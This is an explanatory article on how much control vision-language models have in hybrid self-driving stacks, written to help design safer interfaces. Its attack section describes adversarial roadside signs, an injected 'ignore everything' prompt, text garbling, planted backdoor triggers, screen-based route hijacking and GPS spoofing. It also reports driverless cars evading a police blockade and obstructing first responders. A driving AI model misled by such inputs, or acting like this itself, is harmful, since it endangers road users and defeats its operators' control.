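# How much authority a vision-language model holds within hybrid driving stacks

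## Driving software and where a vision-language model fits in

A driving stack is all the software between an automated vehicle's sensors and its steering, throttle and brakes. For most of the field's history, engineers have built the stack as a chain of separate programs. One finds the objects around the car, another forecasts their movement, another plans a path, and the last turns that path into steering and pedal commands. In *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues trace this arrangement to the vehicles of the DARPA Urban Challenge, a robot-car race that the US defense research agency held in 2007.

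In the past few years researchers have added vision-language models (VLMs) to driving software. A VLM is a neural network that takes in images and text and produces text, or internal features derived from both. How much control it has depends on the software around it. In some cars an older planner receives the VLM's output as a suggestion, while in others that output is the path itself.

### One camera frame through a conventional stack

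A front camera might record a street with a van stopped in the lane, a pedestrian near a crosswalk and, beside the van, a hand-painted board that reads "road closed, turn left". *Programming Autonomous Machines* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes the software of a commercial level-4 vehicle, one that drives without a supervising human within set limits. The vehicle's cameras deliver 30 frames a second, and its LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distance directly, delivers 10 scans a second.

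Perception comes first. One neural network looks for objects in the image, another looks for them in the laser scan, and a fusion step merges the results with radar data into a single list. The image may have to wait for this step. In Apollo, an open-source stack, fusion starts only when a laser scan arrives (Pham, Costa and colleagues, 2025, *ADPerf*). Perception then passes on the list without the image. The list includes the van and the pedestrian, and it may include the board as an obstacle, but it leaves out the words on the board.

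A tracking step then links each object to its earlier positions, and a prediction step uses those positions and the object's heading and speed to forecast where it will go over the next few seconds. Both run at 10 Hz in the system Liu and colleagues describe. By this point, about 100 megabytes of sensor data per second has shrunk to 200 kilobytes.

Planning also runs at 10 Hz and produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of planned positions and speeds for the next few seconds. *Planning component design* describes how Autoware, another open-source stack, does this. Behavior modules decide whether to change lanes, enter an intersection or stop at a line. They pass on a rough path, with points about a meter apart, and the bounds of the area where the car may drive. Motion modules compute the trajectory within those bounds, which usually covers ten seconds in steps of a tenth of a second.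 A separate validation step checks the trajectory and can start an emergency response.

Control makes the car follow the trajectory. According to Autoware's *Control component design*, one controller computes the steering and another computes the speed and acceleration, then a gate limits abnormal values such as a sudden jerk of the wheel. Autoware's */control/command/control_cmd* specification gives a rate of about 33 final commands a second, so the controller can correct itself several times while the steering is still responding. If commands arrive too rarely for the car's current speed, the car makes an emergency stop. The vehicle in Liu and colleagues' account needs a command every 10 milliseconds, so when perception misses its deadline, control has to issue a command without up-to-date perception.

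These rates measure how often each stage runs, not how long one frame takes to pass through all of them. *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (He and Shi, 2025) measured an average of 522 milliseconds from perception to decision on a real vehicle running Autoware. At 40 miles an hour, the car travels more than nine meters in that time. Passing messages between programs took about 369 of those milliseconds, and a faster messaging method cut the total to 290. So even without a large model, a conventional stack is slower than its clock rates suggest.

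The planner described so far is a classical planner, which searches or optimizes over trajectories using cost functions and constraints written by engineers. A learned planner is a neural network trained on examples of driving to output a trajectory, and it has no explicit constraints unless someone adds them. Autoware's *Architecture 2.0* uses a rule-based planner by default, but a launch setting can replace it with a learned one, and the same validator checks whichever is running. Written constraints still depend on perception, because a rule against hitting obstacles covers only the obstacles that the perception system has detected.

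### What the model is, and why developers want one

A VLM has an image encoder, which turns pictures into lists of numbers, and a language model, which continues a sequence of text. A connecting network converts the encoder's numbers into a form the language model can process alongside words. Given a camera frame and a question such as "what should the car do?", the VLM generates a text answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

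A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a VLM extended so that it also outputs motion, usually a trajectory. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, write the general form as

$$a_t = H(F(x))$$

Here $x$ is the input at one moment: camera images, sometimes laser scans, an instruction in words, and the car's speed and steering angle. $F$ is the VLM, and $H$ is the part that converts its internal result into an action $a_t$. The action can be a list of future positions, a profile of speed and curvature, or direct values for steering, throttle and brake. It can also be a behavior command, a short phrase such as "slow down" or "change lane left", which papers often call a meta-action.

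The argument for adding a VLM is that it can help in rare scenes. Autoware's planner receives a map, detected objects and obstacles, and the state of each traffic light, among other inputs. It gets the location of stop lines from the map. None of these inputs can convey the meaning of a sentence that a road crew painted on a board that morning, so the conventional stack would treat the board as an obstacle to drive around, while a VLM can read it. VLMs also learn associations from huge collections of images and text that driving datasets seldom label. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a siren, which means that other traffic should yield. Engineers could write rules for sirens and painted boards, but they could not write one for every unusual situation.

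The drawback of that common sense is that a model can give a sensible-sounding answer without using the image. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty et al., 2026) tested VLMs on driving questions and found that they often relied on language patterns to produce plausible decisions. Some confidently recommended a maneuver when given no image. Because "slow down for the pedestrian" is good advice on so many streets, a model can score well with that answer even if it fails to detect the pedestrian.

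### Delay and distance

Delay is one of two weaknesses that shape nearly every design. Each new token depends on those before it, so a model that reasons in text before deciding takes longer the more it writes. *RAD-LAD*, a planning paper from March 2026, reports that most language-based planners run at about 2 to 3 Hz, while an ordinary planning stage runs at 10 Hz. Its own system reaches 10 Hz with reasoning by producing a trajectory in a single pass and adding written reasoning only when time allows.

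Even when it doesn't generate long explanations, a vision-language model has little time to compute each command. *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses a driving model with seven billion parameters, small by current standards, in a simulator that advances in steps of 50 milliseconds. When the model reprocessed its recent history at every step, it needed 89 to 169 milliseconds. The original version of that driving agent ran on every second step and repeated its previous command in between. Engineers have narrowed the gap by rearranging the work, but a large model that runs from scratch on every frame is still too slow.

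The other weakness is poor judgment of distance. *Seeking in Space* (2026), a general test of spatial reasoning, found that 20 of 23 models typically underestimated distances. When given the most useful views, GPT-6.1 Sol, the best of the strong models it reports on, came within 25% of the true distance in 89% of its estimates. For a car 40 meters ahead, a 25% error is 10 meters, and about one estimate in nine was off by more than 25%. The test was not about driving, but *From Sight to Foresight* (2026), which included outdoor driving scenes, similarly found that models did better on directions and spatial relations than on distances, displacements and speeds. *Consistent Yet Wrong* (2026) found that the models' distance answers were least responsive to the visual evidence in long-range outdoor scenes, where a driver most needs to know the distance.

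Training on driving data cut the distance error of the model in *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) by 40.9% on one benchmark. The paper attributes the improvement to familiar cues, such as the regular spacing of lane markings, streetlights and parked cars, rather than to precise geometry. The model presumably estimates distance less accurately on streets without these cues.

These two weaknesses make a VLM best suited to questions that can wait half a second and need no measurement, such as whether the road ahead is closed, and least suited to deciding exactly when to brake.

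### Ways of connecting the model

Researchers have responded with two broad arrangements. In a single-system design, the VLM itself produces the driving action. In a dual-system stack, a slow VLM works alongside a faster planner that runs many times a second. The name alludes to the psychology of fast and slow thinking. The VLM sends a message when it has one, and the planner keeps using it until the next arrives. If the VLM runs at 2 Hz and the planner at 10 Hz, every message affects five rounds of planning, and the street has already changed by the last round.

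*ColaVLA* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) draws the line in much the same place as Hu and colleagues, but the line is less sharp than it looks. Hu and colleagues classify DriveMLM, an early system, as end-to-end because its language model outputs the driving decision, but that decision goes to the planner of a conventional modular stack, which works out the car's motion. What receives the VLM's output is a better guide to what the car might do than this classification.

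In DriveMLM, the VLM picks a behavior command, such as "change lane left", and sends it to a classical planner. The planner searches for a trajectory that carries out the command within its written constraints.

The receiver can also be a learned planner. In Senna, one of the dual-system stacks that Hu and colleagues describe, a VLM outputs its decision in words and a neural network converts that into a trajectory. Other stacks instead pass the planner features, the numbers inside the VLM, which carry more information than words but can't be read directly by engineers.

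The model could also propose a whole trajectory for another system to check before the car follows it. Autoware's *Trajectory Selector* is designed to check trajectories from any kind of planner. Every 100 milliseconds, it gathers candidates and tests each one with modules for safety and traffic rules. The code exists, but Autoware 2.0.0 does not launch it yet. For now, only one planner runs at a time, and if it is the learned planner, its first candidate goes directly to the ordinary validator.

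End-to-end driving removes the separate planner. One model, such as Waymo's research model EMMA, takes in camera images and outputs a trajectory or control values. Only the controller that follows the trajectory remains downstream.

Some developers keep the VLM out of the car and use it during training to teach a smaller driving network, which then drives without it. The smaller network retains whatever it learned from the VLM, good or bad.

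### How someone could manipulate the model

Any of these models can be wrong. A manipulated model is a VLM whose output someone has changed on purpose, and there are broadly three ways to do this.

The scene is the most exposed input. Anyone with access to the roadside can put text where a camera will see it, and a model that can read a genuine "road closed" board can read a fake one. An attacker can also use patterns instead of words, because neural networks sometimes respond strongly to shapes and textures that mean nothing to a person. The model's construction offers little protection. In Peng and colleagues' system, for instance, the driving prompt, the camera features and the state of the car enter the VLM as one sequence, with nothing to separate instructions from the content of the camera images.

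Altering a driving model's text input requires more access, whether to an app, a network connection or the car's own software. This text can include more than a passenger's request to "turn left at the next intersection". Jiang and colleagues describe systems that give the model written navigation instructions and traffic rules, retrieve records of similar past scenes, or exchange short written messages with other vehicles. Someone could insert a false sentence into any of these inputs.

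Someone who can add examples to the training data or change the model's parameters can tamper with a driving VLM before the car leaves the factory, teaching it to behave normally until a chosen trigger appears, perhaps a particular sticker or phrase. Developers rarely train these models from scratch. Many of the systems that Hu and colleagues list start from publicly released models such as Qwen or LLaMA, and several of the datasets rely on automatic labeling, so a developer may inherit a fault that someone else planted.

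The attack routes differ in who can use them and how long the effect lasts. A false sign works on one street until somebody removes it, while a tampered model affects every car that runs it. The downstream planner cannot detect either attack from the instruction it receives. "Change lane left" reads the same whether the model correctly identified an open lane, made a mistake or was misled by a false sign.

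## What it means for a model to hold authority over a vehicle

The model's authority is the set of motions that someone could make the vehicle perform by changing only the model message. The model message is whatever the VLM passes to the rest of the stack, which may be a command, a hint, features or a trajectory. Since the planner can't tell a false command from a sound one, judging a driving stack requires considering what the car would do on any message the planner might receive.

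### The definition

Let $s$ be the situation, which includes the road, the people on it, the car's speed and destination, and whatever the rest of the software has stored. Let $m$ be the model message and $M$ the set of all messages that the interface allows. If $F(s, m)$ is the motion the vehicle performs, the model's authority in that situation is

$$A(s) = \{F(s, m) : m \in M\}$$

The situation stays fixed while the message varies, so the set leaves out harm that comes from a bad sensor or an outdated map.

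Suppose a van has stopped in the lane, another car is passing on the left, and the model can send the planner four commands: "keep lane", "slow down", "stop" and "change lane left". The planner's own sensors detect the passing car, so it responds to "change lane left" as it does to "keep lane", by stopping behind the van. The four commands produce only three different motions. Once the other car has passed, the planner can change lanes, and each command produces a different motion. A claim about the model's authority over the whole vehicle therefore has to cover every situation in which the vehicle drives.

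The set $A(s)$ means little without a baseline, $F(s, \varnothing)$, the motion the car performs when no message arrives. If the car would hit an unlit trailer with or without the model, the collision belongs to $A(s)$, but the model adds nothing to the danger. Engineers choose the baseline, which might be to continue with the ordinary planner, repeat the last command or stop.

The same choice matters when a message makes no sense. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025), a robustness benchmark for driving models, inserted a sentence into the prompt telling the model to ignore everything and answer "HAHA". Even short injections of this kind could override both the camera images and the model's reasoning. No planner can carry out "HAHA", so what the car does next depends on how its engineers handle invalid messages. (An attacker can also exploit silence or delay, but that influence doesn't pass through the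 content of a message.)

### Where the idea comes from

The term "authority" is borrowed from computer security, where it has a narrower meaning than in ordinary English. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro use "permission" for what a program may do directly and "authority" for the effects it can cause, including those it causes through other programs. In their example, Alice may read a password file and Bob may not, but Alice sends Bob copies of the text, so Bob has authority to read the file without having permission. Karp (2026) gives a shorter example in a mailing list post. A user with permission to call a service has authority to update a database if the service makes that update in response to the call. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) proposes formal definitions of both terms, with bounds on each.

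A VLM in a hybrid stack usually has no direct access to the steering, but it sends messages to a planner that does, and the planner acts on them.

In the 1970s, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out the principle of least privilege, under which a program should have only the privileges its job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or error. Miller and Shapiro point out that "privilege" could mean either permission or authority, and that the difference is enormous. They compare two Unix commands that copy a file. The `cp` command receives two file names as text, so it needs the power to open any file its user could name. With `cat`, the user's shell can open the two files first and hand over only those. Both commands produce the same copy, but `cat` needs far less authority. Likewise, a VLM whose job is to report whether a road is closed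 could do so with a yes or no. An interface that accepts a whole trajectory from it gives it much more authority than the job requires.

The mathematical form comes from control theory. A reachable set contains every state a system can get to from a given start, under all the inputs it might receive. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (Anand, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a review of attacks on systems such as power grids, describes how researchers compute this set when an attacker supplies some of the inputs. Under one yes-or-no measure it covers, the system is secure if the reachable set doesn't overlap a set of dangerous states.

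Most of the methods in that review rely on known equations for the system. Researchers often draw a simple shape, such as an ellipsoid, around the true reachable set, and a loose shape makes the system look more vulnerable than it is. A learned planner has no such convenient equations. Engineers can feed it many messages and record the motions, but testing finds only some of the motions in the set, so it makes the planner look less vulnerable than it is.

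### Four classes of harm

Most motions in $A(s)$ are harmless. Harmful authority is the part that falls into one of four classes:

$$H(s) = A(s) \cap (C_s \cup R_s \cup O_s \cup D_s)$$

In situation $s$, the four sets contain the motions that cause a collision, break a traffic rule, obstruct other people or divert the car from its destination. The sets depend on the situation because the same hard stop is harmless in an empty parking lot and dangerous in front of a truck.

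Most attack research focuses on the collision class. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) presents a typical case: a car is waiting for pedestrians to use a crosswalk, and an attacker holds up a sign to make the car's model choose to proceed. The class also includes crashes that the car provokes, such as a rear-end collision after it brakes needlessly.

A car can break traffic rules without hitting anything. *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* (Woodard, November 2026) describes a driverless Waymo in San Francisco that tried to get around police cars while they were holding back traffic. The incident illustrates the harm but isn't evidence of an attack. Borderline cases in this class need some care, since in many places a driver may cross a solid line to get past a stopped van.

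A stationary car can do harm by obstructing others, though this is easy to overlook because the car seems safe. Moon (2026), in *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*, reported that NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, had identified a pattern of such interference by driverless cars and demanded a solution from their makers. Saltzer and Schroeder included the same kind of harm in their three categories of computer security violation. They called it "denial of use", in which an intruder keeps legitimate users from their information, even if the intruder can't read or change it.

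Diversion means the car goes somewhere its passenger or operator didn't choose. *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019) gave an early and strict definition of this attack, which it calls hijacking. The attack succeeded only if the car took the attacker's chosen direction at an intersection without a collision or any other infraction. In simulation, the attack worked for five of the six combinations of intended and hijacked direction.

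A collision rate can't measure harmful authority, because a perfect diversion, in the last of these classes, leaves every ordinary safety metric unchanged.

### What makes the set larger or smaller

The set of messages a vision-language model can send to the planner limits how many different motions it can cause. If the planner always responds to the same command in the same way, a list of five commands allows at most five motions in any one situation, while a trajectory written as coordinates allows a practically unlimited number. But the number of possible messages is a poor measure of authority, because a single command to reverse could matter more than a hundred grades of "slow down".

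A large vocabulary of messages does less harm if a downstream component can reject them. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object. The equivalent here is to check every message before it affects the car. A check that runs only on lane changes lets all other messages through unchecked.

When a computer refuses to open a file, the file stays closed. A car at speed can't do nothing, so when it rejects a proposed motion it performs a fallback, such as a controlled stop. The fallback then replaces the rejected motion in the set. If the fallback is a stop in the lane, a manipulated model can block a street by repeatedly sending unacceptable proposals. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend that a system deny access by default, since a mistake then tends to produce a refusal, which is safe and soon noticed, but on a road the safety of a refusal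 depends on where the car stops.

A model's authority also depends on how long its messages stay in force. At 40 miles an hour, a car covers about 54 meters in three seconds, so "Change lane left" might be harmless when the model sends it and dangerous by the time the car moves over. A planner can use an old command fairly safely if it looks for a gap again in every cycle. If it checks only when the command arrives, the model keeps its authority over the car even though traffic may have changed since the model's last input. Computer systems can take a similar shortcut by remembering the result of an earlier authority check to save time, and Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to examine such proposals skeptically.

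The value of a check depends on what the checking component can sense for itself. If it learns about the road only from the VLM, it can compare a trajectory only with the VLM's account of the scene, and a manipulated model can make the two agree. It can check the VLM's claims about obstacles against a separate laser scanner, but not claims about the color of a traffic light, which the scanner can't measure. Under the principle Saltzer and Schroeder call separation of privilege, a lock that needs two keys is stronger than a lock that needs one, provided that different parties hold the keys. Two neural networks that process the same camera image don't fully meet that condition, because one fake sign might fool both.

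### The worst message and the messages an attacker can get

$A(s)$ includes the motion for every message that the interface allows, even one that no attacker knows how to produce. A second set covers only the messages that a particular attacker can induce:

$$A_{\text{att}}(s) = \{F(s, m) : m \in M_{\text{att}}(s)\} \subseteq A(s)$$

Anand and colleagues similarly separate an attack's impact from its likelihood. They measure impact by imagining an attacker who causes as much disruption as possible without setting off an alarm, and gauge likelihood by imagining one who uses as few resources as possible. In their example of a power network, an attacker who targets one generator must also corrupt other components to stay undetected. The number ranges from two to six depending on the generator, so an attack on the generator that requires the fewest is the most likely.

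Experiments on driving models show that the two sets can differ greatly. Burbano and colleagues tested plain signs on DriveLM, a driving system that asks a VLM a series of questions about the scene. The VLM was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which has since been superseded. Signs reading "Go Onward" and "Proceed" failed, and the model correctly chose to stop for the pedestrians. When they kept the word "Proceed" but changed the sign's colors, the attack worked. Their full method searches over wording and colors together. On images that the search hadn't used, the resulting signs produced the attacker's chosen answer about 82% of the time, compared with 2% without an attack.

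That figure measures messages. Whether a car would then drive into the crosswalk depends on $F$, and a planner that detects pedestrians with its own sensors might keep the car stopped.

Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring motion in *ReasonBreak*. They attacked two versions of Alpamayo, NVIDIA's driving model, which writes out its reasoning and produces a trajectory. The attacker could only garble the text input, with odd capitals, scrambled words and wrong characters. In one test, they tried many garbled versions on recorded scenes until one worked. In the other, the model drove a simulated car, and they applied a single random corruption to its text input at each step.

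The simulated car's path worsened beyond a set threshold in 72% of runs with the first version and 48% with the second. Some outputs that the interface allows were harder to produce. The search made the model skip its reasoning entirely in 5% to 9% of cases on recorded scenes, and never in the simulated drives. Malicious instructions in clean, correctly spelled text had little effect. The upper bound the paper claims for attack success applies only to the kinds of garbling it tested, not to painted signs or tampered training.

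An attack can disrupt a vehicle's path without steering it where the attacker wants. *SteerTrace* (2026) tested robot models and measured both whether a task failed and whether the robot's action moved toward a chosen target. Earlier attacks sometimes caused failures but barely moved the action toward the target. The paper's own attack did both. An attacker who wants a crash at any time may only need to cause failures, but diverting a vehicle requires moving its actions toward a chosen target.

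Defenses also differ in which set they shrink. Teymoorianfard and colleagues removed stray characters from the text and corrected words against a small vocabulary before the text reached the model. This cut the success rate of attacks on the first model's reasoning as a whole from 84% to 43%. It shrank $A_{\text{att}}$ for one kind of attacker but did not change $A$. A downstream check that blocks a dangerous motion shrinks $A$ for all attackers, including those nobody has anticipated.

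For that reason, the larger set is the better basis for a safety claim. Miller and Shapiro say that such conservative bounds give a reliable "no" or a "maybe". No message can cause a collision that lies outside $A(s)$, but if the collision lies inside, someone still has to find out whether an attacker could produce the message. Treating every "maybe" as a "yes" would rule out designs that are useful and hard to attack.

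### What authority is not

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts automated driving into levels from 0 to 5, according to how much of the driving the system does and whether a human has to supervise or take over. The level describes how the human and the whole system divide the work, but doesn't specify which component makes which decisions. A level-4 robotaxi could carry a VLM that only describes the scene to its passengers, while a level-2 car, whose driver must supervise at all times, could have a VLM that produces every trajectory.

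Authority also differs from accuracy, because it depends on what the car would do with a wrong message, not on how often the model sends the right one. Replacing a model with a more accurate one behind the same interface leaves $A(s)$ unchanged and may not make an attack harder. Burbano and colleagues also tested InternVL, an openly available model, on the unseen driving images. It gave the attacker's target answer 33% of the time with no attack, far more often than GPT-4o, but the signs raised this only to 51%. They attribute GPT-4o's greater vulnerability to its better reading of text, the same ability that makes a VLM useful at a hand-painted detour sign.

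Legal responsibility falls on people and companies. After robotaxis blocked first responders, Texas adopted rules that require licensing and emergency response plans for autonomous fleets, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). An operator has these duties no matter how much control its cars give a VLM.

### Three hard cases

A channel that carries a single bit, "brake hard" or nothing, can give a model more authority than one that carries pages of detailed scene description to a log file. The one-bit channel can stop the car on a highway. If nothing in the car reads the log, every message sent to it leaves the motion at $F(s, \varnothing)$, so the model has no authority through that channel despite its far larger vocabulary.

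Greer, Keskar and colleagues (2026), in *Vision and Language*, suggest how such a bit might behave even without an attacker. They built a hazard alarm for a front camera using CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a phrase. Two versions detected a hazard at some point in 96% and 99% of the hazardous clips, but also raised an alarm in 66% of clips of normal driving. A third version, which required two kinds of prompt to agree, cut the false alarms to 30% of clips and still caught 92% of hazards. Greer and colleagues recommend the alarm only for flagging possible risk. It would cause needless stops if connected directly to the brakes, and they note that excessive caution can lead to rear-end crashes and deadlock at intersections. A model with caution-only authority, which can make the car more careful but never permit a riskier motion, can therefore still cause harm.

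By the definition, a model that only reports the color of a traffic light can send the car through a red light if the planner always accepts its reports, because $F(s, \text{"green"})$ is a motion into the intersection. This is true even though an engineer's diagram would place the model in perception, with no control over the car. It is Bob's case again, with the planner in Alice's place. If the planner entered the intersection only when the model and a second, independent light detector both reported green, the model alone could no longer cause the violation. It could still hold the car at a green light by reporting red, which is obstruction.

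The hardest case is a series of turns, each legal and safe, that ends at a place an attacker has chosen. If the definition covers only the next few seconds, it finds no harm at any step. It has to cover sequences of messages:

$$A_T(s) = \{F_T(s, m_1, \ldots, m_T) : m_1, \ldots, m_T \in M\}$$

Here $F_T$ is the whole drive that results when each message takes effect in the situation the earlier ones created. Control theorists already analyze sequences this way. For example, *Quantifying impact on safety from cyber-attacks on cyber-physical systems* (2022) computes which states remain safe under every admissible sequence of attacks. The number of possible sequences grows fast, since choosing left, right or straight on at each of ten intersections gives 59,049 of them, though many lead to the same place.

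*Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates such a diversion in simulation. The attacker drives in front of the victim with a screen on the back of the vehicle and shows images prepared in advance, each designed to induce a particular turn. A rear camera records the victim's response, and if the car doesn't turn sharply enough, the screen switches to a stronger image. The method keeps both vehicles within the traffic rules. It brought the victim to the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes, without access to the victim's planned route or its model's live output.

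A downstream check could catch this only by comparing the drive with the passenger's requested destination, and it would need trustworthy location data to do so. Attackers can falsify location data too. *All Your GPS Are Belong To Us* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues) studied how to manipulate road navigation with false GPS signals, and noted that random false positions are easy to notice because they trigger directions that don't fit the real surroundings. *Security of GPS/INS based On-road Location Tracking Systems* (Narain, Ranganathan and Noubir) computed the destinations an attacker could reach without raising an alarm, even when a monitor compared GPS with the vehicle's motion sensors. Such attacks can escape detection because city streets follow such regular patterns that the turns on a false route can match those on the real one.

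## Choosing a behavior for a classical planner

A developer who wants a VLM's common sense without its poor judgment of distance can let the model choose a behavior and have a classical planner choose the trajectory. Because the planner considers only trajectories that satisfy its written constraints, a wrong command from the model can only change which of those trajectories the car follows. This protection depends on what the constraints cover, and some systems let the model change more than the behavior.

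### From a command to a trajectory

On the street with the stopped van, the VLM receives camera images, the car's speed, the next turn on the route and a prompt that lists the allowed behaviors. It generates one of them, perhaps "change lane left". A short program then translates the phrase into a path to follow, the center line of the left lane, and a target speed of 8 meters per second. Some systems also translate it into cost weights, which determine how the planner trades off goals such as a smooth ride and an early arrival. An optimizer then looks for the trajectory that best fits these values without violating a constraint.

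One common method is model-predictive control (MPC). The optimizer plans a few seconds ahead, the car carries out the first fraction of a second of the plan, and the optimizer starts again with new sensor data. In a simple version, it chooses the controls $u_0, \ldots, u_{N-1}$ that minimize

$$\sum_{k=1}^{N} \left[ w_p \lVert p_k - p_k^{\text{ref}} \rVert^2 + w_v \left(v_k - v^{\text{ref}}\right)^2 \right] + w_u \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \lVert u_k \rVert^2$$

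subject to these constraints at every step $k$:

$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k), \qquad u_k \in U, \qquad \text{dist}(x_k, O_{i,k}) \ge d_{\min} \text{ for every } i, \qquad x_k \in L_k$$

Here $x_k$ is the car's state, including its position $p_k$ and speed $v_k$, and $u_k$ is its steering and acceleration. The weights $w_p$, $w_v$ and $w_u$ set the penalties for leaving the reference path $p_k^{\text{ref}}$, missing the target speed $v^{\text{ref}}$, and steering or braking hard.

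The constraints require the motion to follow the car's physics, $f$, and stay within its steering and braking limits, $U$. The car must also keep at least $d_{\min}$ away from the predicted position $O_{i,k}$ of every obstacle and stay within $L_k$, the set of states that traffic rules allow. For example, $L_k$ would exclude the far side of a stop line while the light is red. The optimizer can increase one cost term if that reduces another by more, but it cannot break a constraint to reduce the total cost.

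In the narrowest form of this design, the VLM's command changes only $p_k^{\text{ref}}$ and $v^{\text{ref}}$. A wider interface also lets the model set the weights. If the model can edit the obstacle list or the traffic rules as well, it controls the constraints themselves. As long as no message can do that, and at least one trajectory satisfies the constraints, the model's authority stays inside the set $X(s)$ of trajectories that satisfy them:

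$$A(s) \subseteq X(s)$$

Senna and other stacks with a learned planner have no such bound unless someone adds it.

### What four systems let the model set

Three systems from 2023 used language models that are now far out of date, but their interfaces still show the range of choices. In *DiLu* (Wen, Fu and colleagues, 2023), GPT-3.5 drove on a simulated highway by picking one of five actions every second: speed up, keep speed, slow down, or change lane left or right. Its prompt contained a text description of nearby vehicles and records of similar past situations, but no images. It drove for 30 seconds without a collision in 70% of test runs, and in 35% with denser traffic and an extra lane.

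The short list of actions didn't prevent crashes because the software below it didn't prevent them either. An action in this simulator changes the car's target lane or target speed, and a simple controller tracks the new target. Farama Foundation's *Control*, the simulator's current documentation, gives the acceleration as

$$a = K_p (v_r - v)$$

where $v$ is the car's speed, $v_r$ is the target speed and $K_p$ is a constant. Nothing in the formula depends on the vehicle ahead. Before a lane change, Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.controller* tests whether the car can reach the lane from its position, not whether another car is already there. If the model picks "speed up" behind a slow truck, the car hits the truck unless a later action prevents it.

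Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DriveMLM*, replaced the module that chooses behaviors in Apollo with a VLM that takes camera and lidar input. The VLM picks one of four speed decisions and one of five path decisions, such as "borrowing" a neighboring lane to get around an obstacle. In simulation, DriveMLM scored 76.1 against Apollo's 71.4. It completed more of each route but had a slightly worse infraction score. When an unfamiliar object blocked the lane, Apollo stopped behind it, while DriveMLM borrowed the next lane and drove past.

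*LanguageMPC* gave its model access to the cost function. Sha, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *LanguageMPC*, connected GPT-3.5 to an MPC controller with the cost

$$C = C_{\text{trk}} + C_{\text{act}} + C_{\text{saf}}, \qquad C_{\text{saf}} = w_{\text{saf}} \sum_i (d_i - \hat{d}_i)^2$$

The first term penalizes deviation from a reference trajectory. The second penalizes harsh control and deviation from an acceleration and steering angle that the language model suggests. In the third, $d_i$ is the distance to vehicle $i$ and $\hat{d}_i$ is the desired distance. The system therefore penalizes unsafe distances rather than prohibiting them with a constraint. The language model selects the weights, including $w_{\text{saf}}$, from a pool that engineers prepared. It also selects the reference trajectory and the vehicles that the controller should ignore.

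This extra authority improved the driving. LanguageMPC had three collisions across 125 difficult simulated scenes, compared with 13 for the same controller with fixed weights. All three happened in emergency obstacle avoidance, where a slow vehicle suddenly appeared ahead. The language model took about 2.5 seconds to reach an ordinary decision and under 1.5 seconds in an emergency, so the controller kept driving on the old settings until the new decision arrived.

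*Bridging Large-Model Reasoning and Real-Time Control via Agentic Fast-Slow Planning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent system that restores the hard constraint. A small VLM in the car turns the front camera image into a list of objects with the type, distance and direction of each. A larger language model in the cloud receives the list and returns a sequence such as "left, keep, right", along with a driving style that sets the target speed. The list has no field for the words on a sign, so the cloud model never receives the text of a hand-painted board, real or fake. A manipulated VLM could still report false objects.

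The planner then uses A*, a standard search method, to find a path across a grid. The cost of each step depends on its distance and on how well it fits the model's sequence. Following the sequence lowers the cost, contradicting it raises it a lot, and delay raises it a little. An MPC controller tracks the path ten times a second and must keep a minimum distance from every obstacle. A language model also adjusts the search costs after each failed attempt. In one example, it lowered the cost of delay from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0.3, until the turns lined up with the obstacles.

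Chen and colleagues present the model's directions as soft costs, so that the search can recover from a bad one. But they count a path as valid only if it completes the whole sequence of directions by the time it reaches the goal. A false "left" therefore forces the planner to include a left move somewhere. They leave checking the directions to future work.

In simulation, counting only successful runs, the system finished about 12% sooner than plain MPC and reduced the largest sideways deviation by about 45%. The target speed was only 4.2 meters per second (about 15 km/h). At that speed, the car would travel about 17 meters in the 4.13 seconds the cloud model took on average to answer.

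| System | What the model sets | What keeps the car away from obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| DiLu | One of five actions | Only the model's own choice of action |
| DriveMLM | One of 20 pairs of speed and path decisions | The conventional motion planner |
| LanguageMPC | Cost weights, suggested controls, a reference trajectory and which vehicles to ignore | A cost that the model can reweight |
| Agentic Fast-Slow Planning | A sequence of directions, a driving style and search costs | A hard minimum distance in the controller |

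### Why setting weights gives more authority

When a model picks from a list, engineers have already decided what each item means in numbers. Suppose the translation program turns command $c$ into the planner settings $\theta(c)$. With 20 commands, the planner can receive only 20 settings, and engineers can test each one in thousands of simulated scenes. A model that writes the settings itself can choose any of those 20 and many others that nobody tested. If $\Theta$ is the full range it may write, then $\{\theta(c)\} \subseteq \Theta$, and so

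$$A_{\text{list}}(s) \subseteq A_{\text{weights}}(s)$$

A small example shows what the additional settings can do. Suppose the reference path leads right up to the stopped van, because the planner drew it without considering traffic, as LanguageMPC does. The desired gap is 10 meters, and $d$ is the gap the car actually leaves. With only a tracking cost and a safety cost, the optimizer minimizes

$$w_{\text{trk}}\, d^2 + w_{\text{saf}} (d - 10)^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad d = \frac{10\, w_{\text{saf}}}{w_{\text{trk}} + w_{\text{saf}}}$$

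Given the same command, "stop behind the van", the car stops 9 meters from the van if the safety weight is nine times the tracking weight, 5 meters away if the weights are equal, and 1 meter away if the tracking weight is nine times the safety weight. A hard minimum of 3 meters would leave the first two gaps unchanged and raise the last to 3 meters, so the model could still make the car stop uncomfortably close but not dangerously close.

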